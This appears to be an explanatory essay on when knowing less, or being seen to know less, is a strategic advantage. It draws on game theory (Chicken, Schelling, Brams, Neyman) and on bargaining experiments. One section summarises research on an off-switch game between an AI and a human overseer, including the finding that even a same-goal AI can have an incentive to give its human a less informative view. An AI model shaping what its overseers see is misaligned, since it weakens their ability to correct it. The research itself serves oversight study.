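# When limited modelling of other agents is a strategic advantage for AI systems

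## What it means to model another agent, and why more information usually helps

Opponent modelling means predicting another agent's choices, beliefs or goals and using those predictions to choose one's own action. The name comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, though researchers now use it for modelling partners as well as rivals. Poker programs, negotiating software and self-driving cars do it in some form, and so will AI systems that have to deal with one another.

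Good predictions normally help the agent that makes them, but there are exceptions. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose one driver can foresee exactly what her rival will do, and he knows she can. He resolves to go straight. She foresees this and swerves, because a crash is the worst outcome for both of them. She loses because her foresight let him count on her to swerve. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, call this the paradox of omniscience.

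*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, defines a model as a function that takes some part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other agent's next action, goal or class of behaviour (such as "aggressive"). A model can be simple and imperfect. In fictitious play, an early example from 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy. An agent can also plan without modelling its particular opponent. Chess programs traditionally did this by assuming a worst-case opponent who never errs, until researchers showed that using knowledge of a real player's weaknesses could produce better results.

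### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that is higher the more the player likes the outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. The table below gives the payoffs for Chicken, with the row driver's first in each cell.

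| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. In Chicken, the best response to swerving is to go straight (4 beats 3), and the best response to going straight is to swerve (2 beats 1). Each driver's best action depends on what the other does, so each has a reason to predict the other's choice. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), by contrast, defecting is the best response to either choice.

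| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player who only wants the best response can find it without knowing anything about the opponent. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two such players end up with 1 each.

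A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy picks among actions at random, with set probabilities. Randomising helps in rock-paper-scissors because an opponent can't predict the next move of a player who chooses each one with probability one third. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, a study of repeated play, notes that people are bad at randomising and fall into patterns that an attentive opponent can exploit. Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Chicken is not zero-sum, since both drivers lose if they crash.

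A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* breaks this into two conditions, that every player acts optimally given their beliefs about the others and that those beliefs are correct. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, mutual defection. Chicken has three. In two of them, both in pure strategies, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves half of the time. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach, and they prefer different ones.

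The order of play can determine which player does better. The leader chooses first, and the follower sees that choice and responds. In rock-paper-scissors, everyone would rather follow. In Chicken, the leader goes straight and gets 4, and the follower gets 2.

### Orders of theory of mind

Predicting a player who is also predicting others involves reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others theory of mind, and they divide it into orders. *Logic in the Lab* (2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts about the world, and each higher order as reasoning about somebody's reasoning at the order below. For example, "Alice knows that Bob wrote a novel under a pseudonym" is a first-order attribution, and "Bob knows that Alice knows it" is second-order.

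Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, built simulated players of these orders. The zero-order player tracks only how often its opponent picks each option. The first-order player assumes its opponent is zero-order and works out what that opponent expects it to do. The second-order player assumes its opponent is either zero-order or first-order and has to learn which, and the pattern continues up to order four. The players met in every pairing in two games, over hundreds of rounds.

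In hide and seek, a zero-sum game, the player who modelled more deeply always did better, although her lead shrank as the gap in modelling orders widened. In battle of the sexes, which rewards players for coordinating, being out-modelled did no harm. Orders above the second brought no advantage, and first-order players with more sophisticated partners got the best results.

In other simulations, De Weerd and colleagues also found that second-order players earned more than first-order ones, and first-order players more than zero-order ones, in both competition and repeated mixed-motive games. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) summarises this work. In *HARBOR* (2025), which used bidding agents built on language models, knowing rivals' true personas raised one agent's profit rate from 23.45% to 26.18%, but second-order modelling did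 not always increase profit.

It is hard to measure how many layers of belief current AI systems can track, because a question can mention several layers without requiring a system to reason through each one. For example, a fourth-order question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and each knew that the others were watching, that one shared event is enough to answer it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in one existing benchmark required a separate event for every layer of belief. On new questions that all met this requirement, four frontier models asked for direct answers averaged 73.5% correct at first order and 20.0% at fourth. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People who could not reread the stories got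 about 9% correct at the fourth and fifth orders combined.

These low scores reflect errors in tracking who knows what at least as much as any fixed limit on the models' ability. In a study by You and colleagues, the models wrote down once who saw what and who knew of it, and an ordinary program then looked up the answers. On the narrative questions, accuracy averaged 76.6% across all five orders, compared with about 55% when the models reasoned step by step in words.

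### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision maker

When no one is reacting to an agent, the value of knowing more can be proved mathematically. I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with a horse race. A bettor can stake $1 on Red Rum, gaining $1 if the horse wins and losing $1 otherwise, and can hear a free tip before deciding. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win half of the time, and the bettor gives the horse a 0.8 chance after a favourable forecast and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. Without the tip, the chance is 0.55, so betting is worth 10 cents on average. With the tip, the bettor bets only after a favourable forecast. This gains an average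 of 60 cents half of the time, so it is worth 30 cents overall. If the tipster were useless, the bettor could bet as before and lose nothing by listening.

The general proof is the same thought in symbols. Let *h* stand for the possible states of the world, *p* for the possible results of looking, and *a* for the available acts. Write Cr(*h*, *p*) for the agent's probability that the state is *h* and the result *p*, and *a*(*h*) for the payoff of act *a* in state *h*. Then

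$$\sum_p \max_a \sum_h Cr(h,p)\,a(h) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_p \sum_h Cr(h,p)\,a(h)$$

On the left side, the agent sees the result before choosing the best act for it, while on the right it must choose one act to cover every result. The agent on the left could still choose that same act after every result, so the left side cannot be smaller.

David Blackwell had reached a related result by comparing sources of information in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He counts one experiment as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician who has the first can match any pattern of expected losses that the second makes possible. One sufficient condition is that the second experiment's signal is the first's with random noise added, since anyone with the first signal could add the noise and be no worse off than someone with the second. In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse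 only for problems with two possible states. In the modern theorem, presented in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, the two conditions are equivalent.

Good's proof assumes that looking takes no time or other resources, and that the agent maximises expected payoff and updates its probabilities in the standard Bayesian way. The guarantee holds only in expectation, since a particular tip can mislead. Most important here, the proof also assumes that looking does not affect any event on which the payoffs depend, though it may change the agent's beliefs about those events.

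Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for a solitary agent whose observation is blurred. In their example, an observer glances at an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions, and can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the observer pays 60 cents for a bet on "even" that would return $1, and loses. At every position, the glance makes the wrong answer look more likely. Philosophers dispute whether this correctly describes what the observer learns from a glance, and in any case the loss comes from the blurred observation, not from another agent reacting to the observer.

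### The step that fails when others react

The inequality above uses the same probabilities on both sides. That can be wrong in a game, because the state *h* includes what the other player does, and the other player may act differently if they learn that the first player is going to look.

A player's rival may behave one way, *q*, when he believes that she cannot see his move, and another way, *q′*, when he believes that she can. Good's argument shows that seeing the move is at least as good as not seeing it against *q*, and likewise against *q′*. But she must choose between not seeing against *q* and seeing against *q′*, and no theorem ranks those two options. In Chicken, if her rival is going straight, she gets 2 by acting on what she sees and 1 by disregarding it. Acting on it is the right choice, but she still gets less than the 3 or 4 she could have had if he had swerved.

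A lone agent is protected from harmful information only because it can ignore it. She can also ignore what she sees, but that does not help her here, because her rival has no reason to expect her to do so. If he goes straight and she ignores it, she will crash. The teaching site Game Theory 101 describes this as a credibility problem, in which ignorance can make a cooperative strategy believable and private information can destroy that belief, after which the other player turns to conflict.

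### Four limits that people run together

"The agent does not model its opponent" can describe at least four conditions, which call for different designs and leave the agent with different abilities.

| Limit | A driver in Chicken with this limit | What the driver can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not observing the other's move | Looks away from the road | Guess the move from past races, and swerve |
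| Not simulating the other | Has a copy of the other car's software and does not run it | Watch the road and respond |
| Lacking the capacity to model | Is a rock resting on the gas pedal | Nothing |
| Modelling without responding | Has torn off the steering wheel | Predict the crash, but not avoid it |

Players who move at the same time don't observe each other's moves, but they can still model each other. The driver who looks away, for example, may have an excellent model of her rival.

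Simulating another agent means running or analysing it to learn what it will do, an option mostly limited to software. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider programs that can read each other's code. If each begins by running the other, neither finishes, so at least one must limit its simulation for the pair to reach a decision.

The rock comes from a comment on the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, where the commenter observed that a rock can beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. A zero-order player in the simulations of Devaine and colleagues is a milder case, since it learns from its opponent's choices without modelling the reasoning behind them. Capable systems are also limited in how well they can model others. Albrecht and Stone note that learning a model of another agent is NP-complete even if that agent is only a finite automaton, a strategy with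 a fixed number of internal states. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

The driver who tears off her steering wheel is making a commitment, which is a binding restriction on her future choices that others can observe. She still knows what she knew before, but she can no longer act on it, so she cannot swerve if her rival has done the same.

### Limits that others know of, and secret ones

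Brams and Kilgour's driver rips off her steering wheel in full view of the other driver, because doing so can help her only if he sees it. If she does it secretly, he behaves exactly as he would have otherwise. Good's theorem then applies again because his behaviour is fixed, so losing an ability cannot raise her payoff and may lower it.

Likewise, in Brams's *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, omniscience leads to a perfect predictor's defeat only if the opponent knows about it. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected on these grounds to the standard examples of harmful information, which compare the equilibria of two separate games, one with a better-informed player and one without. Neyman placed both situations inside a single larger game of incomplete information and proved that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's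 information improves. On this analysis, the harm in the standard examples comes from the change of game, which the other players know about, rather than from the extra information.

A driver's payoff depends on what her rival believes about her as well as on what she can do. She does best if everyone wrongly believes she is blind, because others make way for her and she can still swerve if they do not. Every agent therefore has a motive to fake a limit, and the others have good reason to doubt any limit they cannot check.

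## Games in which seeing the other player's choice costs the player who sees it

How much a driver in Chicken loses by seeing her rival's choice depends on what would have happened if she hadn't seen it. Suppose first that neither driver can see the other's choice. If her rival swerves with probability *q*, she expects 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* from swerving and 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q* from going straight. Both equal 2.5 when *q* is one half. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight half of the time, they crash in one race out of four, and each averages 2.5.

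If she can see his choice before she makes her own, and he knows this, he goes straight, as any leader in Chicken would, and she swerves. They no longer crash, and their combined payoff rises from 5 to 6, but his payoff rises by 1.5 to 4 while hers falls by 0.5 to 2.

Chicken also has two pure equilibria, and her loss is different if the drivers would otherwise have played one of those.

| What the drivers would do if she could not see | Her payoff then | Her payoff if she sees and he knows it | Change |
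|---|---|---|---|
| She goes straight, he swerves | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Each goes straight half of the time | 2.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| She swerves, he goes straight | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Seeing the other player's choice never helps her in this table, but the payoffs don't determine which row applies. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a general difficulty. When a game has several equilibria, the measured value of information depends on which equilibrium before the player gets it is compared with which equilibrium after.

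### Schelling on being out of reach

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argues that ignorance can help a bargainer when both parties would rather agree than not but want different terms. He starts with an example of commitment, in which a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who sees the bet can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

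When two bargainers can commit at the same time, being unable to learn of the other's commitment can be an advantage. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller bargaining by letter, where signing a letter binds the sender immediately but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters with incompatible demands cross in the mail, there is no sale. But suppose one party, say the buyer, cannot receive mail and the seller knows this. No letter from the seller can deter the buyer from making a demand, so the seller has to hold back if there is to be a deal.

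Schelling (1980) added everyday cases in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A couple argue by telephone over where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by naming a place and hanging up. A motorist takes the right of way when it isn't his, while avoiding looking at the policeman directing traffic. The policeman would have to ticket a driver who saw his signal and defied it, but he has little reason to stop one who merely seems stupid.

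In each case the other person has to notice that the message did not get through. Schelling illustrates this with soldiers facing a riot. A rioter who wrongly believes that a soldier will understand his threat may make it, fail to influence the soldier, and then feel obliged to carry it out, leaving both worse off. So the soldiers should keep moving, catch no one's eye and act as if they cannot tell one rioter from another. Schelling concludes that genuine ignorance can help a player whose opponent recognises it and takes it into account.

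This kind of ignorance is harder to create on purpose. Schelling observes that no player can persuasively commit to forgetting something, and that people use intermediaries instead. For example, governments want accurate income figures for their statistics, but citizens will not supply them if the tax office can read them, so the statistical agency has to guarantee that it will keep the figures from the tax office.

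These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, and Schelling admits that an observer can rarely tell whether someone used such a tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. He also warns that both sides may be able to use it and so risk a stalemate.

### Brams's paradox and the dispute over its resolution

The political scientist Steven Brams counted the games in which, as in Chicken, being able to foresee the other player's choice hurts the player who can do it. He was writing about theology, so his players are an omniscient superior being and an ordinary person who knows she is omniscient. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found that in six of them, including Chicken, the person can secure his best outcome while the superior being doesn't get hers. In two more, the person gets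 his second-best outcome and the superior being gets one she ranks lower than second. Both players would prefer a different outcome in those two games, but her omniscience prevents them from reaching it.

That makes eight of the 78 types of game. The count doesn't measure how often people or machines meet each type, but it suggests that foresight is harmless or useful in most simple games. In the exceptions, the person must have a choice that turns out well for him once the superior being adapts to it, and adapting must be in her interest.

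Brams's solution is to treat the first choices as setting only an initial outcome. The players can then switch in turn, each looking ahead to where the switching will end. Suppose the person first goes straight and the superior being swerves, so that he has 4 and she has 2. She can then switch to going straight, which puts both of them at 1, and he would rather swerve and get 2. She then has 4 and stops. Going straight first therefore no longer secures his advantage. Mutual swerving becomes stable under the same rules, because a player who leaves it to get 4 starts a sequence that ends with that player at 2.

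The remedy works only if the players can enter the worst outcome and then leave it unharmed. Two governments might be able to do this by putting their forces on alert and then standing them down, but two drivers heading towards each other cannot, because their worst outcome is a crash.

Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, which are represented by a single table of choices and payoffs. He adds that other divine properties can also be a handicap in these games. He grants omniscience one advantage, which arises when players each try to maximise the other's payoff. Such players can end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone, but this could not happen to an omniscient player.

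Jordan is right about the original game, since Brams escapes the paradox only by changing the rules. But the change shows that the superior being suffers because her response is the last move and her opponent can count on it. If she can credibly keep moving, her foresight is no longer a weakness.

### A card game in which the power to look is harmful

Learning a fact about the world, like learning the other player's choice, can leave a player worse off. The standard example is a card game associated with Kamien, Tauman and Zamir's *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*. A dealer draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour aloud, and then the second player names one. Suppose each player gets 2 if they name the same colour. Otherwise, the player who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

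If neither player has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour to the first. This gives him an even chance of getting 6, an average of 3, whereas naming the same colour would give him 2. The first player also averages 3.

Now suppose the dealer shows the card to the first player in front of the second. She knows the colour, so he would get nothing by disagreeing with her. He therefore repeats whatever colour she names, and they get 2 each. Lying would not help her, because he would copy the lie and they would still get 2 each. Both players get 1 less than if she had not seen the card.

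Just being able to peek can hurt her. If she could peek for free without his noticing, he would have to suspect that she had, because peeking raises her payoff from 3 to 6 against a player who disagrees with her. Both players again get 2 in every equilibrium. She would gain by giving up the ability to peek, provided he could see her do it.

Kamien and colleagues studied outsiders who, like the dealer, have information that matters to the players. They call such an outsider a maven and describe which outcomes the maven can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players.

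The card game also helps explain Neyman's claim that a player cannot lose when only her own information improves. Suppose a first player who has not looked names a colour at random, and the second player gives probability ε to her having looked. He then believes the colour she names is right with probability (1 + ε)/2. Disagreeing is worth 6 × (1 − ε)/2 = 3(1 − ε) to him, which is more than the 2 he gets from agreeing as long as ε is below one third.

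| His probability that she has looked | Her payoff if she has looked | Her payoff if she has not |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | 6 | 3 |
| Above one third | 2 | 2 |

Within either row, looking does not lower the first player's payoff, and in the first row it doubles it. She loses only by moving from the first row to the second, which depends on the other player's beliefs. If he wrongly suspects her of looking, she loses just as much as a player who did look.

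### Which games punish the player who sees

In zero-sum games, information never hurts the player who has it, even if her opponent knows that she has it. Her equilibrium payoff equals the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. Since she can ignore extra information, she keeps all her old strategies and gains new ones, so this guarantee cannot fall. Her opponent's knowledge cannot lower it either, because it already allows for the worst he can do.

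In Chicken, by contrast, she can guarantee herself 2 by swerving, whether or not she can see. She gets more than 2 only if her rival swerves to avoid a crash, and he has no reason to do so once he learns that she will get out of his way. Schelling therefore says that ignorance offers no such advantage in zero-sum games, and that moving first can never be an advantage in them either when the players are rational and fully informed.

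#### Whether the second player backs off or follows

In the many games that lie between pure conflict and pure cooperation, it helps to ask how a player's best response changes when the other player does more of something. McNamara, Wilson and Houston (2006) answer this for games between animals in *Is it better to give information, receive it, or be ignorant*. They start from an evolutionarily stable strategy, which, once common, cannot be outperformed by any rare alternative, and compare choosing at the same time with choosing in sequence.

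If each player's best response to a higher choice by the other is to choose lower, the player who moves first does best and the player who moves second, after seeing the first one's choice, does worst. Players who choose simultaneously do better than the second mover but worse than the first. If the best response to a higher choice is to choose higher too, both players do better moving in sequence than simultaneously, and either the first or the second mover may gain more.

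A standard economic example of the first case, which Bertschinger and colleagues also use, has two firms choosing how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the second firm can see the first one's output, the first makes 6 units and the second's best response is to make 3. The price falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9.

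In the second case, two shops choose prices. The number of units each shop sells is 12 minus its own price plus the other shop's price, and again neither has any costs. If they choose simultaneously, each charges 12 and earns 144. If the second shop can see the first shop's price before setting its own, the first charges 18 and the second charges 15.

| | Each player, choosing simultaneously | First player in sequence | Second player, who sees the first choice |
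|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choosing output | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Shops choosing prices | 144 | 162 | 225 |

Both leaders take advantage of the follower seeing their choice. The first firm produces a lot to make its competitor produce less, which hurts the competitor. The first shop wants its competitor to charge more, so it raises its own price, which sends customers to the competitor. A follower should therefore want to see the leader's choice if the leader's best way of influencing her also benefits her. Chicken resembles the choice of output, because each driver backs off when the other is more aggressive.

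#### How general the harm is

Bertschinger and colleagues prove a much broader claim, that almost every game can be altered slightly so that a player receives more information and ends up with less. They describe the noise in what a player observes by a list of adjustable numbers, θ. Let *V*(θ) be her expected payoff in equilibrium, and *f*(θ) the amount of information that she gets, measured by how far her observations shift her probabilities on average. For a small change δθ in the noise, the value of information is the change in payoff divided by the change in information:

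$$\frac{\nabla V(\theta)\cdot\delta\theta}{\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\delta\theta}$$

∇*V* points in the direction in which her payoff rises fastest, and ∇*f* in the direction in which her information rises fastest. If there are several numbers to adjust, these two directions almost never line up exactly, so some change increases her information while lowering her payoff, which makes the ratio negative. Because Bertschinger and colleagues work with tiny changes, they can also follow a single equilibrium as it shifts and do not have to choose between several.

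The theorem does not imply that a player in a typical game should avoid seeing more clearly, since it allows any change in the noise. It is so general partly because it measures the amount of information without regard to its use. For example, a thermometer might become more precise on warm days and less precise near freezing. It could then carry more information overall, but a farmer who worries only about frost would be worse off, even though the weather does not react to the farmer. Bertschinger and colleagues say that the result can fail when only certain changes in the noise are possible.

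There are also games in which everybody gains from better information. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of them. Once the players in these games have the better information, one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other they could achieve, so they have no conflict over which outcome to aim for. They could still achieve anything that was possible with poorer information by ignoring the improvement, so they cannot have had a better outcome before. Blackwell's lone statistician is a special case of these games.

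### When information becomes very cheap

So far the player has either seen the other's choice or not. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, put a price on it. A player can pay an "oracle" for a chance to learn her opponent's move before she chooses, and a larger payment buys a higher probability of an answer. The oracle is always right when it answers and otherwise stays silent. Her opponent knows how the oracle works but does not see how much she pays. (Running a copy of an AI agent before dealing with it is a similar kind of purchase.)

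In the first example, two players each pick option one or option two. The buyer wins 1 from her opponent if both pick option one, 2 if both pick option two, and nothing if they differ. Without an oracle, each player picks option one with probability 2/3, and the buyer wins 2/3 on average. If her opponent kept to these odds and she always knew his move, she would win 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, an average of 4/3.

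He does keep to them at first, even as the oracle gets cheaper and she buys more answers. But once she has bought a 50% chance of an answer, he starts to avoid option two, where he loses 2 if found out. She stops buying a higher chance, and further price cuts only make him avoid option two more often. When answers cost almost nothing, he nearly always picks option one and she averages close to 1. Cheap information has therefore raised her payoff by 1/3, half of what she would have gained if he had not adapted.

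With a third option worth 4, he first stops choosing that option, which is the riskiest, and then the one worth 2. Perfect information would bring her 12/7, or about 1.71, if he did not adapt, but because he does, she again gets about 1.

Both examples are zero-sum, so the buyer never ends up worse off than she was without the oracle. They show that more accurate observation can stop helping well before it is perfect, because a player who expects to be seen switches to a choice that is safe even if seen.

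In Chicken, having to pay to see the other player's choice can protect a player. Young and Belmonte note that an oracle selling this information leaves pure equilibria unchanged. If a driver already expects her rival to swerve, she has no reason to pay for confirmation. She can go straight without looking, and his best response is still to swerve. This equilibrium would not survive if he chose first and she always saw his choice.

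### A human who does not model her AI assistant

In all the harmful cases above, the players want different things. When players want the same thing, information can instead be harmful because one player fails to model the other. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an AI system and a human who have the same payoff but see different facts. The AI can act immediately, shut itself down, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the AI off.

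If the human and the AI follow the best available pair of strategies, giving either of them more information never lowers their expected payoff. This holds partly because the human learns something from being asked. In one example, the AI has code for deleting files and knows which type it is, while the human knows which operating system her computer has. The AI runs one type immediately and asks the human about the other, so a human who understands this can tell from the question which type the AI has.

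Garber and colleagues then consider a human who ignores what the AI's choice reveals. She allows the action if it looks good on average given her own observations, and the AI responds as well as it can to her habits. They prove that giving this human more information can lower the payoff for both. (More information for the AI still cannot.)

This can happen in a version of the file-deletion game with different numbers. The table gives the shared payoff from running the code in each of six equally likely cases. Not running it gives a payoff of 0.

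| Operating system, which the human sees | Code of type X, which the AI sees | Code of type Y, which the AI sees |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −2 | +4 |
| Version 1.1 | −4 | +1 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Type Y is worth running on every version, so the AI runs it without asking and asks the human only about type X. Suppose at first that the human can see only whether she has some version 1 or version 2.0. She refuses on version 1, because its four entries average −1/4, and agrees on version 2.0. The payoffs over the six cases add up to 11, an average of about 1.83.

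Now she learns the full version number. On version 1.0 she averages −2 and +4 to get +1, so she agrees. But the AI never asks about type Y, so every time she agrees on version 1.0 they lose 2. The total drops to 9 and the average to 1.5. If she had considered why the AI was asking, she would have realised that the code was type X and refused, and the average would have stayed at 1.83.

In Chicken, a driver who cannot model her rival may gain because he swerves for her. The human here gains nothing comparable. The AI knows about her limitation and adapts to it as helpfully as it can, but its interests don't conflict with hers, so it has nothing to concede, and her limitation only removes options from both of them.

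Garber and colleagues give two reasons why a human might ignore the AI's choice when working out her own policy. In experiments, people who cannot coordinate beforehand tend to reason only one or two steps about each other. Finding the best pair of strategies is also NP-hard, whereas a human who ignores the AI's choice can work out her own policy quickly. Even an AI with exactly the same goals as this human can have an incentive to give her the less informative view.

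## Choosing not to look in bargaining and cooperation

Most of the players so far could not decide whether to see the other player's choice, but people in real dealings often can. A negotiator can leave a letter unopened, and an employer can decide not to ask why a job went wrong. If the other side knows about the refusal, they may act differently.

### Refusing to see a demand

Suppose a man and a woman have 100 points to divide, and each names a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. The man goes first, and the woman can choose in advance whether to see his demand before making hers.

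If she sees his demand and cares only about points, her best option is to take what is left. He knows this, so he demands 99 and leaves her 1.

Now suppose she has refused to see his demand, and he knows this. Her demand can't depend on his, so asking for 99 no longer pushes her down to 1. Each has to guess what the other will demand and ask for the rest. He still speaks first, but they are in effect choosing simultaneously. Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is a Nash equilibrium, and two people with nothing else to guide them will probably settle on 50 each.

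Refusing to look has made her his equal. To become the leader, she would also have to set her demand first and let him learn it, as the wife in Schelling's story does when she names a restaurant and hangs up.

Refusing to look helps her only if he learns of it. Otherwise he will assume that she looked and ask for 99, and if she asks for 50, they both get nothing.

*Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) tested this game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Participants played 15 rounds in the same role, with a random partner each time, and earned 20 Danish kroner (about $3.60) per 100 points. In one version, the first player learned whether the second player had refused to see his demand. In another, he did not. In a third, the second player decided whether to look only after he had made his demand, and in a fourth, she always saw it.

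When the first player would know whether the second player had looked, fewer than 40% of second players refused to look in the early rounds, but more than 85% refused by the end. The refusal rate averaged 70.7% in this condition, compared with 18.2% when the first player would not know and 11.2% when the second player chose whether to look after the first player had made his demand. Players who benefited from looking mostly looked from the start, but it took several rounds for players to learn when refusing would benefit them.

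The table gives average demands and earnings in the first two versions.

| | First player's demand | First player's earnings | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows that she looks | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| He knows that she refuses | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| He does not know, and she looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| He does not know, and she refuses | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

Second players who refused to look at the first player's demand earned about 15 points more than those who looked if the first player knew their choice, and about 12 points less if he didn't. The players decided for themselves whether to look, and the refusals that first players knew about came disproportionately in later rounds, so experience may explain part of the 15-point gap. But second players in the version without a choice, who always saw the demand, averaged only 34.6 points.

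First players earned about 46 points whether or not the second player openly refused to look, because her extra points came from bargains that would otherwise have failed. On average, first players asked for far less than 99, and second players who saw a greedy demand often wrecked the deal on purpose. In the version without a choice, 32% of second players did so when the first player asked for 70, and 70% did when he asked for 80. This willingness to punish already gave them much of the protection that not looking provides. Refusing to look therefore raised the second player's earnings from about 31 points to 46, while in theory it would raise them from 1 to 50. An agent that always accepted whatever was left would have more to gain from not looking.

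Participants seem to have learned from results, since second players who had earned more after earlier refusals were more likely to refuse again. Poulsen and Roos contrast their findings with an experiment on competing firms, in which participants could either set their output early or wait to see their rival's. Setting it early was always better, yet a substantial share kept waiting. Poulsen and Roos suggest that dividing a sum of money is easier to understand, because participants in the other experiment also had to work out how output affected profit.

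### Not knowing what an offer does to the other side

A bargainer can also avoid learning how her offer affects the person who receives it. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) studied this in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* with 592 participants in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer offers a responder one of two options, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The payoffs from an accepted offer depend on which of two equally likely cases applies, and the responder always knows which.

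| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | Proposer €6, responder €1 | Proposer €6, responder €5 |
| **Option B** | Proposer €4, responder €5 | Proposer €4, responder €1 |

The proposer always prefers option A. The responder also prefers it in case 2, but not in case 1, where it leaves the responder with €1. Conrads and Irlenbusch asked responders whether they would accept each option, and varied what the proposer knew and how she learned it.

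| Proposer's knowledge in case 1 | Responders who accepted option A |
|---|---|
| The experimenters told her the case | 11 of 16 |
| The experimenters kept it from her | 15 of 16 |
| She chose to find out | 14 of 35 |
| She chose not to find out | 7 of 12 |
| She tried to find out and succeeded, when half of all attempts failed | 8 of 20 |
| She did not know, by choice or because her attempt failed | 21 of 31 |
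| The responder could not tell whether she had chosen to find out | 8 of 16 |

Proposers clearly earned more when the experimenters withheld information from them, averaging €5.69 compared with €5.19 for those who had it. Nearly all the uninformed proposers offered option A, and nearly all responders accepted it.

The advantage is more doubtful when ignorance is chosen. Responders in case 1 always accepted option B, which gave the proposer €4, so offering option A was better there only if more than two thirds of responders would accept it. When the proposer had openly chosen not to find out, 58% accepted. At that rate, a proposer who stayed ignorant and always offered option A would earn €4.75 on average, while one who found out and offered whatever the responder preferred would earn €5. The groups were small, and Conrads and Irlenbusch found no significant difference in earnings between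 ignorant and informed proposers in this version. When the responder could not tell whether the proposer had tried to find out, 68% accepted, just over two thirds. Ignorant proposers then earned significantly more than informed ones, €5.20 against €4.83, although the informed ones mostly offered option B in case 1 and so gave up the chance of €6.

About a quarter of proposers (24%) chose ignorance when the responder would learn that they didn't know, whether or not the reason was clear. Given the acceptance rates, the other three quarters weren't obviously making a mistake. When the responder would never learn what the proposer knew, only 4 of 32 (12.5%) stayed ignorant. The drop suggests that some proposers used ignorance to influence the responder, not only to spare their own consciences.

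Proposers also disagreed about whether responders would accept option A from an ignorant proposer in case 1. Of the 23 who openly chose ignorance, 19 expected responders to accept, compared with 26 of the 72 who chose to find out.

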